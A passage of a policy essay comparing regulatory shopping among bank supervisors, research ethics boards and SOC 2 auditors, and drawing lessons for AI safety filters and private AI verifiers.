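Banks that choose a lenient supervisor may differ from those that choose a strict one, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how strict the supervisors are. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rule that removed the choice. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting most state banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners don't inspect a bank more often when it is in trouble.

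Each inspection ends with a rating from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 means the bank is sound. A worse rating can bring higher insurance premiums, more inspections and formal orders. The study covers 1996 to 2010. If state and federal examiners were equally strict, each would account for about half of the changes in the table.

| Share of rating changes made by the federal examiner | Banks shared with the Fed | Banks shared with the FDIC | All banks |
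|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| Upgrades | 35% | 46% | 45% |

Federal examiners made an even larger share, 69%, of the downgrades to 3 or worse. On average, their ratings were worse by about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for management quality, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades. They would have had little reason to do so if their exams were only quick checks between more thorough federal ones, which makes that explanation less likely.

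Banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge, but they didn't lend less. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal inspection, so banks were partly preparing for the stricter examiner.

### Lenient ratings and bank failures

States with more bank failures had more lenient examiners. Where a state's failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider. A bank whose own past gap was one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", one rated 4 or 5.

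Agarwal and colleagues think that lenient ratings delayed banks in fixing their problems, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. A local slump could make examiners more forgiving and banks more likely to fail.

The results suggest that slumps make state examiners more lenient. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider, probably because state examiners wanted to protect local jobs and lending. Training and experience also affected the gap, but less. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training gave banks ratings closer to the federal ones.

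The evidence on whether banks had captured their supervisors is weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) gave industry capture as a partial explanation, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption. States whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were stricter. The researchers interpret these moves as a sign that the examiners were skilled. But this test can't rule out that hoping for a bank job makes examiners more lenient, because skilled examiners may be stricter, which could hide the effect.

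State examiners were also especially lenient towards large banks, which pay higher fees and can more easily afford to switch supervisors. This looks like catering, but it could also be because large banks employ more people or are harder to understand.

The rotation study measures how supervisors behave when a bank can't choose between them. It also found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, states with more lenient examiners, which is one sign that banks choose lenient supervisors when they can.

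### Why banks change supervisor

Changing federal supervisors typically takes 15 to 30 days, yet few banks do it. Rosen counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, an average of 85 a year, or 0.7% of banks. About one in ten banks switched at least once. A third of the switches followed a merger, which often forces two banks with different supervisors to pick one.

Other switches also had ordinary business reasons. Chase Manhattan changed the supervisor of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance, and HSBC's US bank took a national charter in 2004 to expand across the country. Banks in a group were more likely to switch if their charter differed from the main bank's, which suggests that some groups wanted to deal with fewer supervisors.

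Fees also affect which supervisor banks choose. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks with up to $500 million in assets, for which fees are a noticeable expense. If the OCC's fees rose by one standard deviation relative to the state's, the share of national banks switching to a state charter each year would rise from 1.6% to 2.2%.

Rosen left out the mergers and compared the remaining switchers with similar banks. Before 1992, switching made little difference to profits. From 1992 on, banks that switched saw their annual return on assets rise by about 0.2 percentage points, or about a fifth, within five years. Failures didn't rise. Based on their accounts at the time of the switch, 1.8% of all switching banks were expected to fail within five years, and 1.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

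Rosen concludes that competition among supervisors was mostly beneficial. Rosen (2003) had found in *Is Three a Crowd?* that supervisors seemed to specialise in helping banks that were changing strategy. Switching also let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and resisted changes that would make their work harder. A deployer can likewise have a good reason to replace a filter if the supplier won't adapt it to a new product.

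The sample ends before the financial crisis, though. Banks that switched supervisors also reduced their capital relative to their assets, which would have mattered more in a crash than in the calm years after 1992.

### What happens to a bank's rating

Rezende covers 1993 to 2012, including the financial crisis, and finds that switching between national and state charters helped poorly rated banks get better ratings. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next inspection, compared with two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks rated 3, a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with half of those that switched.

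Healthier banks may find it easier to switch, since supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled ones. Rezende therefore used differences in fees, which give a bank a reason to switch that is unrelated to its health. On this estimate, switching cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12% to almost zero for national banks, and from 14% to almost zero for state banks. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. In simpler estimates, which can't fully adjust for health, the chance after a switch is about 5%.

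Banks' ratings improved after they switched between state supervisors and the OCC, whichever way they moved. If state supervisors were just more lenient than the OCC, banks moving to the OCC should have received worse ratings. Perhaps each supervisor rated newcomers leniently to attract their fees, which would be catering.

A new supervisor may also take time to find a bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had already noticed "significant weaknesses". The OCC didn't complete a full inspection until June 2008, when it gave the bank a 5, and Silverton failed the next year. Colonial Bank's last move looks more like an escape. The bank left the OCC for a state charter in 2008, while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and failed in 2009.

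Banks that had switched supervisors were riskier than their ratings suggested. Among banks with the top rating at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, those that had switched were about 50% more likely to fail.

These results conflict less with Rosen's than they seem to. When Rezende compared switchers with banks that had similar accounts, without considering ratings, the difference in failures could have been due to chance. The difference was clear only among banks with the same ratings. Switching may therefore have reduced the accuracy of ratings more than it increased banks' risk.

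### Limits on switching

In 2009 the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, said banks should change supervisors only for "legitimate business and strategic reasons". It expected a bank's rating and any required corrective programme to stay in place after the change. It also said the new supervisor should ask the old one about planned downgrades and penalties, which would have covered Colonial's case.

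The Dodd-Frank Act wrote part of this into law. The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and CSBS, 2012) explains that a bank generally can't switch between a national and a state charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or an agreement with its supervisor to fix a significant problem. It can still switch if the new federal supervisor writes a plan for fixing the problem and the old supervisor doesn't object within 30 days.

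The old supervisor must also tell the new one about investigations likely to lead to an order, and share its files on them. Otherwise, a bank could leave just before the order arrived.

The ban would not have stopped Countrywide, which switched from one federal charter to another. Abolishing the OTS closed that route, because the OCC now supervises both federal thrifts and national banks. The regulators acknowledge that most proposed switches fall outside the ban.

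Common minimum rules reduce what a bank can gain by switching supervisors. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC must report to Congress each year on differences between their capital and accounting standards, which makes it harder for one agency to become more lenient than the others without being noticed. But the state and federal examiners in the rotation study applied identical rules and still gave different ratings.

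Banks still respond where the rules differ. Some states now want their interest-rate caps to apply to loans from banks chartered elsewhere. Brian Graham of the consulting firm Klaros Group told Bank Director that this gave consumer lenders "a very significant incentive" to prefer a national charter.

### Which limits would work for filters

A provider could copy the ban on switching supervisors by locking a deployer's filter settings after a serious incident. The lock would also have to prevent the deployer from turning the filter off, which banks can't do because every bank has a supervisor. It should still allow a move to a better filter, and the exception for banks with an agreed repair plan is a good model for this. FoloToy's bear became safer after the company changed its system, and a complete ban could have kept the old weaknesses.

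A provider's lock does little if the deployer can switch providers, as FoloToy apparently did when it turned to Coze. It would help if a provider that suspended a deployer sent the evidence to other providers, who could then ask what had changed before opening an account. Deployers would need a way to appeal, because one provider's mistake could otherwise shut a small company out of the whole market. Even with shared records, a deployer could download an open model and run it without any provider's permission.

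Carrying over old ratings makes less sense for filters than for banks. A bank has the same loans the day after it changes supervisor, so its old rating still applies. But a chatbot with a new filter may block different things, so its old test results could be badly out of date. The equivalent safeguard would be to retest the chatbot whenever its deployer replaces or loosens the filter.

Common minimum rules would transfer more easily, provided they left little to the judgement of whoever applied them. A rule that filters must block "harmful content" could produce the same disagreements as the ratings of bank managers. A rule that filters must block a given percentage of a shared set of test requests would be harder to interpret generously, though someone would still have to choose the requests.

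## Research ethics boards

If an ethics board refuses a medical study, the company behind it can take the study to a second board without mentioning the first. The US government considered a rule to address this but dropped the idea in 2006. The rule would have been similar to the practice in banking, where regulators expect a bank's new supervisor to ask the old one about planned penalties. An undercover test in 2009 showed how much ethics boards can differ.

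### Who chooses the board

In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board before it starts. The requirement covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds and trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a study, ask for changes or refuse it. To approve a study, it must find that the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and that participants will know what they are agreeing to.

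Most boards belong to universities and hospitals. In 1981 the FDA extended the requirement for board review to research outside such institutions, such as in private doctors' offices, and independent boards multiplied. The sponsor, usually a drug or device company, can choose one of these independent boards and pay it for the review.

Speed gives sponsors a good reason to choose independent review boards, whether or not those boards are more lenient. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), independent boards took about 11 days to reach a first decision, while boards at academic medical centres took about 37. Independent boards pay their members and can meet several times a month, but hospital boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs.

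Participants face the physical risk of a bad study and have no say in which board reviews it. The sponsor also bears some of the harm, since injured participants may sue. This puts the sponsor closer to a toy maker than to a driver who wants a polluting car to pass an emissions test.

Most independent boards are businesses, and some officials worried that they would cater to clients by softening their reviews. University boards face this pressure too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's main report that year, *IRBs*, describes one academic centre where research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget.

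### The proposal to disclose earlier reviews

In June 1998 the Inspector General recommended requiring sponsors and researchers to tell a board about any earlier review of the same study. The office had "heard of a few situations" in which a sponsor unhappy with one board switched to another that didn't know about the first. Some independent boards also saw a good case for such a rule. They probably had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, because a board that refuses a dangerous study may lose the client to a rival that approves it.

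Nearly two years after the 1998 reports, the Inspector General complained that few of the recommended reforms were in place, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress IRB System Reform*.

The FDA took up the disclosure idea on 6 March 2002, when it asked the public how often sponsors shopped for boards, what they should have to disclose and to whom, and whether something other than disclosure might work better. The Federal Register's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) summarises the 55 comments the FDA received. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and didn't think it was a significant problem. Many worried that exchanging information between boards would add work and delay studies without protecting anyone.

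HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) also told the FDA that it had no reason to believe shopping happened regularly in research that HHS conducted or supported. The FDA concluded that shopping either didn't happen or wasn't a big enough problem to justify a rule. It told the Inspector General so in February 2005 and announced the withdrawal in January 2006.

The comments are weak evidence that shopping was rare. A board doesn't know that another board has refused a study unless somebody tells it, which is the problem the rule would have addressed. Sponsors who had shopped would have known, but they had little reason to say so in a public comment. The Inspector General was also most concerned about independent boards, but OHRP's view covered little of their work, because nearly all the studies they reviewed in 1998 had no federal funding.

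The evidence that shopping was common is no better, since the Inspector General did not say how many cases there were or describe any. The FDA could have made a rough count. Its inspectors read boards' minutes, which record refusals, and many sponsors send it a form naming the board that approved each drug study. Matching the two would have found at least some studies that one board refused and another approved.

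The practical objections were stronger. A trial at 40 hospitals could go through 40 boards, and telling each board about all the others would create a lot of paperwork, mostly about small changes to consent forms. But the Inspector General had put the duty on sponsors and researchers, so boards wouldn't have needed a system for exchanging information. A rule that covered only refusals would have reduced the burden further.

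### An invented device and three boards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the research ethics board system between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a device that surgeons would place in women's bodies to help them heal after an operation, and forged a researcher's CV and medical licence (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The device matched several of the FDA's own examples of a "significant risk" device.

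They then looked online for independent boards and sent the study to three that seemed to require little initial paperwork. Kutz didn't name the boards, but the FDA later identified the one that approved the study as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado.

| | Coast | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A consent form that a fifth-grader could read | Results of the animal tests that the study plan mentioned | A diagram for recording incisions, and details of when and where tests would happen |
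| Opinion of the study | "Probably very safe" | "Junk" | "The riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| Decision | Approved, 7–0 | Rejected | Rejected unanimously |

The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Coast accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk, although a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. It also approved the study without seeing any results from the animal tests. On its website, Coast advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality.

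The other two boards were much more careful about the device, but no board questioned the forged CV or licence. All three dealt with the company by email or fax.

GAO also set up a fake review board, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" and flexibility. A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, hoping to add one of its clinics to an ongoing trial, and five more companies enquired. The investigators had no medical expertise, but they could legally have approved the new site without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates.

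This is some evidence of demand for quick and accommodating reviewers, but not for lax ones, because a company with a sound study also wants a fast answer. The company apparently sent its study to a board it had hardly checked, which is closer to neglect than to seeking out a lax reviewer.

HHS made that mistake easier by registering the fake board and listing it in a public directory without checking whether the information was true. It also approved an application in which the fake device company named the fake board as its reviewer. One of the boards that rejected the device said the resulting HHS number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

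### What a test of three boards can prove

The test shows that at least one working board would approve a study that two others considered dangerous. Whether the company could start testing on people depended on which board it chose. Coast was an established board that had approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies.

GAO's test can't show what share of boards would approve the study. GAO deliberately picked three boards with light paperwork, which may also be less careful than average. Even if it had picked them at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with an approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO didn't test university boards, so the result doesn't show that independent boards are worse.

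Coast's approval also doesn't show that real sponsors shop for lenient boards, or that competition made Coast lenient. Coast may have been careless for other reasons, such as inexperienced members. The approval also rested partly on a lie about FDA clearance, which gave Coast a reason to skip the risk assessment that an honest sponsor seeking only a second opinion would not have given.

### How Coast lost its clients

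CenterWatch's *CWWeekly April 14th 2008 Issue* (2008) reported that the FDA had sent Coast a warning letter over an improper fast-track review and temporarily stopped it from doing such reviews. A year later Coast still oversaw about 300 active studies by some 3,000 researchers, so most of its clients evidently stayed after the first warning.

GAO presented its results to a House subcommittee on 26 March 2009, and Coast promised sweeping reforms. On 14 April the FDA sent another warning letter, and Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to stop allowing new participants into existing ones. It planned to correct its faults and stay open, but it closed within about two weeks. PharmaTimes' *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship* (2009) quotes a letter to Coast's staff saying that "several key customers have already pulled their studies". The biotech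 company Genentech was reportedly among them, according to The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors* (2009).

Clients left although nobody had found Coast's other approvals unsafe. The FDA wrote in *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) that it had no specific knowledge of inadequate protection in any other study Coast had reviewed. A lenient board is useful to a sponsor only as long as regulators, doctors and participants trust its approval, and once the test became public, Coast's name on a study was a liability.

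Exposure can therefore damage a lax reviewer's reputation and drive away its clients. But under the FDA's restrictions, a trial that stayed with Coast couldn't recruit anyone, so it is hard to say how many clients would have left over the bad publicity alone. Exposing Coast also required forged documents and an investigation of more than a year, which few people outside government could have carried out.

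### Fewer independent boards, and no measure of their quality

Coast handed its work to Chesapeake IRB, another independent board. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that Chesapeake merged with a rival in 2017 to form Advarra. By 2021, Advarra and one competitor, WCG, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed. Independent boards' share of all drug research had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting university research. Together, the two companies reviewed about 44% of all drug research.

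With so few large boards, a sponsor has fewer places to take a study that one of them refuses. But the two companies still compete for clients, and private equity firms have invested in both. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Another said that staff at boards with private equity backing were well trained and had good resources. Neither side had data on whether participants were safer.

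Nobody has a validated way to measure how well a board protects people. If a participant is harmed, the sponsor, the researcher or the hospital may be at fault, and a careless board may oversee only safe studies. Federal inspectors mostly check whether boards follow the rules. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found its most serious category of violation in 4% of its inspections of all boards and 7% of its inspections of independent boards. When it sent boards formal letters about violations, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence about a board's judgement.

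Regulators also rarely inspected independent boards, where inspections might matter most. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. OHRP, which oversees HHS-funded research, completed its first routine inspection of an independent board only in 2022, and found violations.

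Some experts suggest a larger and fairer version of the 2009 test, in which boards would review mock studies to see whether they notice the ethical problems. If 100 boards reviewed the same ten studies, regulators could tell which boards were unusually lenient, and sponsors who wanted a strict board could find one. The boards would have to believe the studies were real, or they might take more care than usual.

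GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS examine ways to measure boards' effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate. HHS held meetings and consulted an advisory committee, which suggested relying on existing standards in the short term. By December 2025, GAO had marked the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new measure.

Federal rules have meanwhile made the choice of board more important. Since 2020, most federally funded studies that involve several US institutions have had to use a single board. In September 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the trials it regulates, and the proposal was still pending when GAO reported in January 2023.

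A single review avoids duplicated work, and the board can see reports of side effects from every site. But it gives fewer chances to catch a mistake. Suppose each board has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If ten boards review the study independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 97%. With a single board, the chance is 30%, unless that board uses the time saved to review more carefully.

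### Naming the board and listing the refusals

Many sponsors send the FDA a form that names the board that approved their drug study. If a board turns out to be lax, the agency can look up the other studies it approved. But the form doesn't show whether a different board refused the study first. Similarly, a company that issues bonds can leave out an unwelcome rating, and a deployer can name its filter without mentioning the stricter ones it tried and dropped.

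Earlier refusals matter even if every board is equally strict. In an invented example, sponsors submit 1,000 studies, of which 100 are dangerous. Each board approves 20% of the dangerous studies and 90% of the sound ones, and the boards make mistakes independently. Every sponsor refused by the first board then applies to a second.

| | Dangerous studies | Sound studies | Share that is dangerous |
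|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the first board | 20 | 810 | 2% |
| Refused by the first board | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Refused, then approved by the second board | 16 | 81 | 16% |

An approval that follows a refusal is about seven times as likely to be for a dangerous study as one that doesn't, although the second board was no more lenient than the first. Knowing about the refusal would reveal the higher risk, which can't be seen from the second board's name and record. The second board could then ask what the first had objected to.

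The example also supports letting sponsors try again. A ban on second applications would have stopped all 97 studies that the second board approves, including 81 sound ones. Disclosing earlier refusals could have a similar effect if the second board deferred to the first. It might also make sponsors reluctant to approach a strict board, which is a danger in Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model of sellers who hide rejections. A sponsor that knows which board is lenient can go there first and will have no refusal to disclose.

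A disclosure rule would also need to cover studies that sponsors withdraw. GAO withdrew its device from both boards that objected, before either reviewed it further. A real company could withdraw at the first difficult question, before the board voted, and truthfully tell the next board that no board had rejected its study.

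## Certification by competing auditors

Businesses that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how the seller protects its customers' data. The seller hires and pays the accountant. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helped companies get these reports, of writing the accountants' conclusions for them. This matters for AI because some lawmakers and researchers want private verifiers to check AI systems and compete for AI companies' business.

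### Who commissions a SOC 2 report and who relies on it

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. Its vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that only a licensed accountant may sign one, and that it should give as much assurance as a financial audit. A report can cover one or more of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and the accuracy of data processing. A "Type II" report also covers whether the safeguards worked over a period, often several months.

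Suppose a hospital buying scheduling software asks for the seller's SOC 2 report because a leak of patient records would hurt the hospital as well as its patients. The hospital is in much the same position as a bond investor. The seller mainly wants a clean report to close the sale.

Many sellers now use compliance platforms, software that gathers the evidence an auditor needs. Some platforms also refer customers to auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, reported that dozens of platforms were on the market and that their advertising put pressure on accounting firms to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some high-volume firms were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those firms, but O'Brien complained a month before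 anyone published the evidence against Delve.

### The leaked reports

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The fraud accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post by someone who worked for a Delve client and compared notes with other clients. The post draws on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The table compares the main accusations with the answers in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

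| Accusation | DeepDelver's evidence | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reports came from one template | The same sentence about device security is in 493 of the 494 drafts | Shared wording is normal, and auditors provide the templates |
| The conclusions came before the audit | Drafts that clients hadn't filled in already contained test results and a verdict | Licensed auditors test the safeguards and issue the final report |
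| A few firms signed almost everything | More than 99% of clients went to the audit firms Accorp or Gradient over six months | Clients can choose their own auditor |
| The evidence was fake | The platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place | These are templates for clients to edit |

For the first finding, DeepDelver counted 493 reports that share particular sentences, though commentators often describe the reports as nearly identical. The shared sentences alone could be innocent, since companies with similar safeguards may describe them in similar words.

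The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the client had no security incidents and no significant changes among its key staff, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every draft. If each company had a 5% chance of such a staff change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 600,000. Every draft also listed cyberattack insurance as a safeguard, but the result beside it was about whether any attacks had occurred, which doesn't show whether the company was insured.

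These were drafts, however, and an auditor could have replaced the text before signing. Delve says the client edits a draft before the auditor tests the safeguards, which partly matches DeepDelver's account of the order of events. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and check the auditors' records of what they tested. DeepDelver does report that their own company passed even though the platform had marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither, but this is the account of one anonymous client.

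### Delve's changes and the investigations

Delve at first denied everything. In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped audit firms that didn't meet its standards, stopped automating anything that involved the auditors' work, and offered free repeat audits. These changes suggest it had found real problems with some auditors, though Kaushik still called the posts a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

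Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal the spreadsheet. If so, DeepDelver's motives may be worse than they seem, but the theft wouldn't make the documents false.

Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The AICPA announced in *System and Organization Controls* that it was looking into the allegations, without naming a firm or reaching a conclusion. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

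The profession also changed how it checks its members. Accounting firms review one another's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that since May 2026 the AICPA has warned reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm looks risky, the reviewer may compare about five of its reports. Identical risk assessments and tests are a sign that the firm hasn't done the work properly. This check would be easy to apply to AI verifiers, but it detects only repeated material, so a lenient verifier could evade it by writing a new report each time.

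Delve also faces at least one lawsuit. LiteLLM, widely used open software that connects programs to AI models, had obtained its security certificates through Delve. In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, and the recruiting company Mercor was among the victims. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a class action in Texas that names Delve, LiteLLM's maker and Mercor as defendants. As of its April report, no court had found any of them liable. In May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the allegations as unproven.

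Even if the claims about Delve are true, a careful audit might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. But the case illustrates that people with no say in choosing an auditor can get hurt. The people suing are Mercor's contractors, whose personal data was at risk and who were several steps removed from the audited software.

### Whether the clients wanted a lenient auditor

DeepDelver's company wanted a cheap report, and DeepDelver writes that "we just wanted to get the job done quickly and move on". Delve promised that the work would take 10 hours instead of hundreds. It first asked for $15,000, but when the company threatened to go to a competitor, it lowered the price to $6,000 with a second certificate and a 200-hour security test included.

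The company also seems to have been deceived, at least at first. It worried that ready-made evidence would never pass an audit, and Delve replied that none of its clients had ever failed one. The company took this as a sign that the process was sound, because well-known startups were using it, though the same reply would have attracted a client looking for a lenient auditor.

Later the company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. When Delve's software listed safeguards the company didn't have for a prospective customer, the company didn't correct it ("we kept our mouths shut"). This client wanted speed, was misled about what it was buying, and then went along with false statements to win sales, so I doubt that a survey asking clients whether they had wanted leniency would get a clear answer.

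Most clients may not have chosen their auditor. Scape, another client, referred in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) to auditors "assigned to the customers". Delve says clients could bring their own auditor, but if nearly all of them accepted the one Delve suggested, Delve was in effect the auditors' customer.

That puts far more pressure on an auditor than a single client could. Suppose a platform sends an auditor 300 clients who pay $1,000 each. The auditor risks losing $1,000 by failing an ordinary client, but $300,000 by annoying the platform. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about this dependence on referrals and about platforms that set the audit fee, impose a deadline or promise customers a "100% pass rate". AI deployers may also use whatever filter or verifier their platform recommends, in which case the platform's incentives will matter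 more than theirs.

Some buyers did notice weak reports. DeepDelver's company found that many large customers never opened its report, but others asked for proof, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't provide any. After the accusations, clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to other platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Clients left once Delve's name became an embarrassment, as they had left Coast, the ethics board that approved a device GAO had made up.

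Customers who never open the report see only the word "certified", like the schools in the earlier example. In *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), Probo complains that careless and careful firms "end up with the same stamp". Probo sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making this complaint. Pawlicki maintains that most companies hire credible auditors. Neither Probo nor Pawlicki gives figures.

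### Private verifiers for AI companies

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to regulate AI through competition between private regulators. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies left to regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which.

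The private regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods. One might test a chatbot with thousands of prompts, while another monitors its live traffic. The risk is that they would also compete on leniency, as New York's garages did. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government oversee the private regulators, with the power to take away the licence of any that fails to deliver the required outcome.

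This works best for outcomes that the government can measure often. For safety filters, the target might be to miss no more than 5% of a secret set of harmful requests. A government laboratory could then retest a sample of certified products each month and would soon find a lax regulator. Lax regulators are much harder to find when the outcome is a rare disaster. If a lax regulator has 50 clients, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, it will take 20 years on average for a disaster to expose the regulator.

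California considered a voluntary version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In its original form, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval, for example if an organisation was no longer independent of the AI industry. The bill did not become law that year. Fathom, a non-profit that supported it, has since promoted much the same design under the name "independent verification organisations".

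The legal defence is the weak point of this design, because it makes a certificate valuable even if nobody believes it. Bond issuers bought a third rating for much the same reason. The defence would also reduce the share of harm that a deployer bears. In the earlier worked example, a deployer whose certificate lowered its share from 25% to 10% would switch to the permissive filter, unless the certifier required the strict one.

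### How to pay a verifier to be thorough

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and private regulators gradually copy whichever behaviour earns the most. It compares two ways for the government to pay the regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

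Bounties can fail because companies learn how thoroughly their regulator checks them. In an invented example, a thorough check costs 30 per company and catches every unsafe one, while a cheap check costs nothing and catches half. Companies behave safely if their regulator uses the thorough check and unsafely if it uses the cheap one. Either payment is 100.

| Average profit per company checked | Thorough regulator | Cheap regulator |
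|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −30 | 50 |
| Vigilant incentive, if the government finds every miss | 70 | 50 |

The bounty pays regulators for catching unsafe clients, so a thorough regulator whose clients are all safe loses money. The vigilant incentive pays that regulator for keeping its clients safe.

The second result depends on the government finding the misses. If it finds only half of them, the cheap regulator earns 75 and comes out ahead. In this example the government has to find more than 60%, so it needs much of the expertise that private regulators were supposed to supply. In Gujarat, repeat checks served to find the misses in factory audits.

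The example also leaves out the companies' freedom to choose their regulator. Suppose the cheap regulator attracts twice as many clients because it is less trouble. It then earns 100 for every 70 that the thorough one earns, even if the government finds every miss. Withholding payment is no longer enough, so the government must be willing to fine the cheap regulator or close it down. Assigning regulators at random, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would remove this advantage, but it would also remove the competition on quality that Hadfield and Clark want.

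Revoking a licence may be difficult. If one verifier certified half the industry, closing it would leave dozens of companies without a valid certificate, so the government might hesitate. Closing a small verifier may achieve little, because its owners can start again under another name. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new accounting firm ordinarily has 18 months before its first peer review is due, and can truthfully advertise in the meantime that it is enrolled in the programme. A licensing scheme for AI verifiers could avoid this by testing applicants on systems with known faults before they take on clients, and by banning the people in charge as well as the firm.

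### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which Clark helped to found, has proposed a federal law under which the companies that evaluate AI models would not need a licence. The government could stop a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft caused a dispute in October 2026, and safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

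The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded to that complaint instead and promised to rewrite that part, so it is unclear whether evaluators will need a licence in the next version.

There are reasonable arguments for not requiring evaluators to have a licence. Few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and a slow licensing process could keep good evaluators out or protect the first few firms from competition. But if no licence is required, the government can't shut a lax evaluator out of the market by revoking it. It would have to rely on other penalties, such as fines for false reports, or on the evaluator's reputation. Delve's clients apparently accepted their auditors' reputation without checking it.

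But a licence alone is a weak safeguard. The law already requires a licensed accountant to sign every SOC 2 report, and DeepDelver found Accorp's licence number already printed in the drafts. If the accusations are true, the licence made those reports more convincing but no more accurate. For either kind of bill, I think it matters more who repeats the evaluators' tests, and how often.

### What existing AI certificates test

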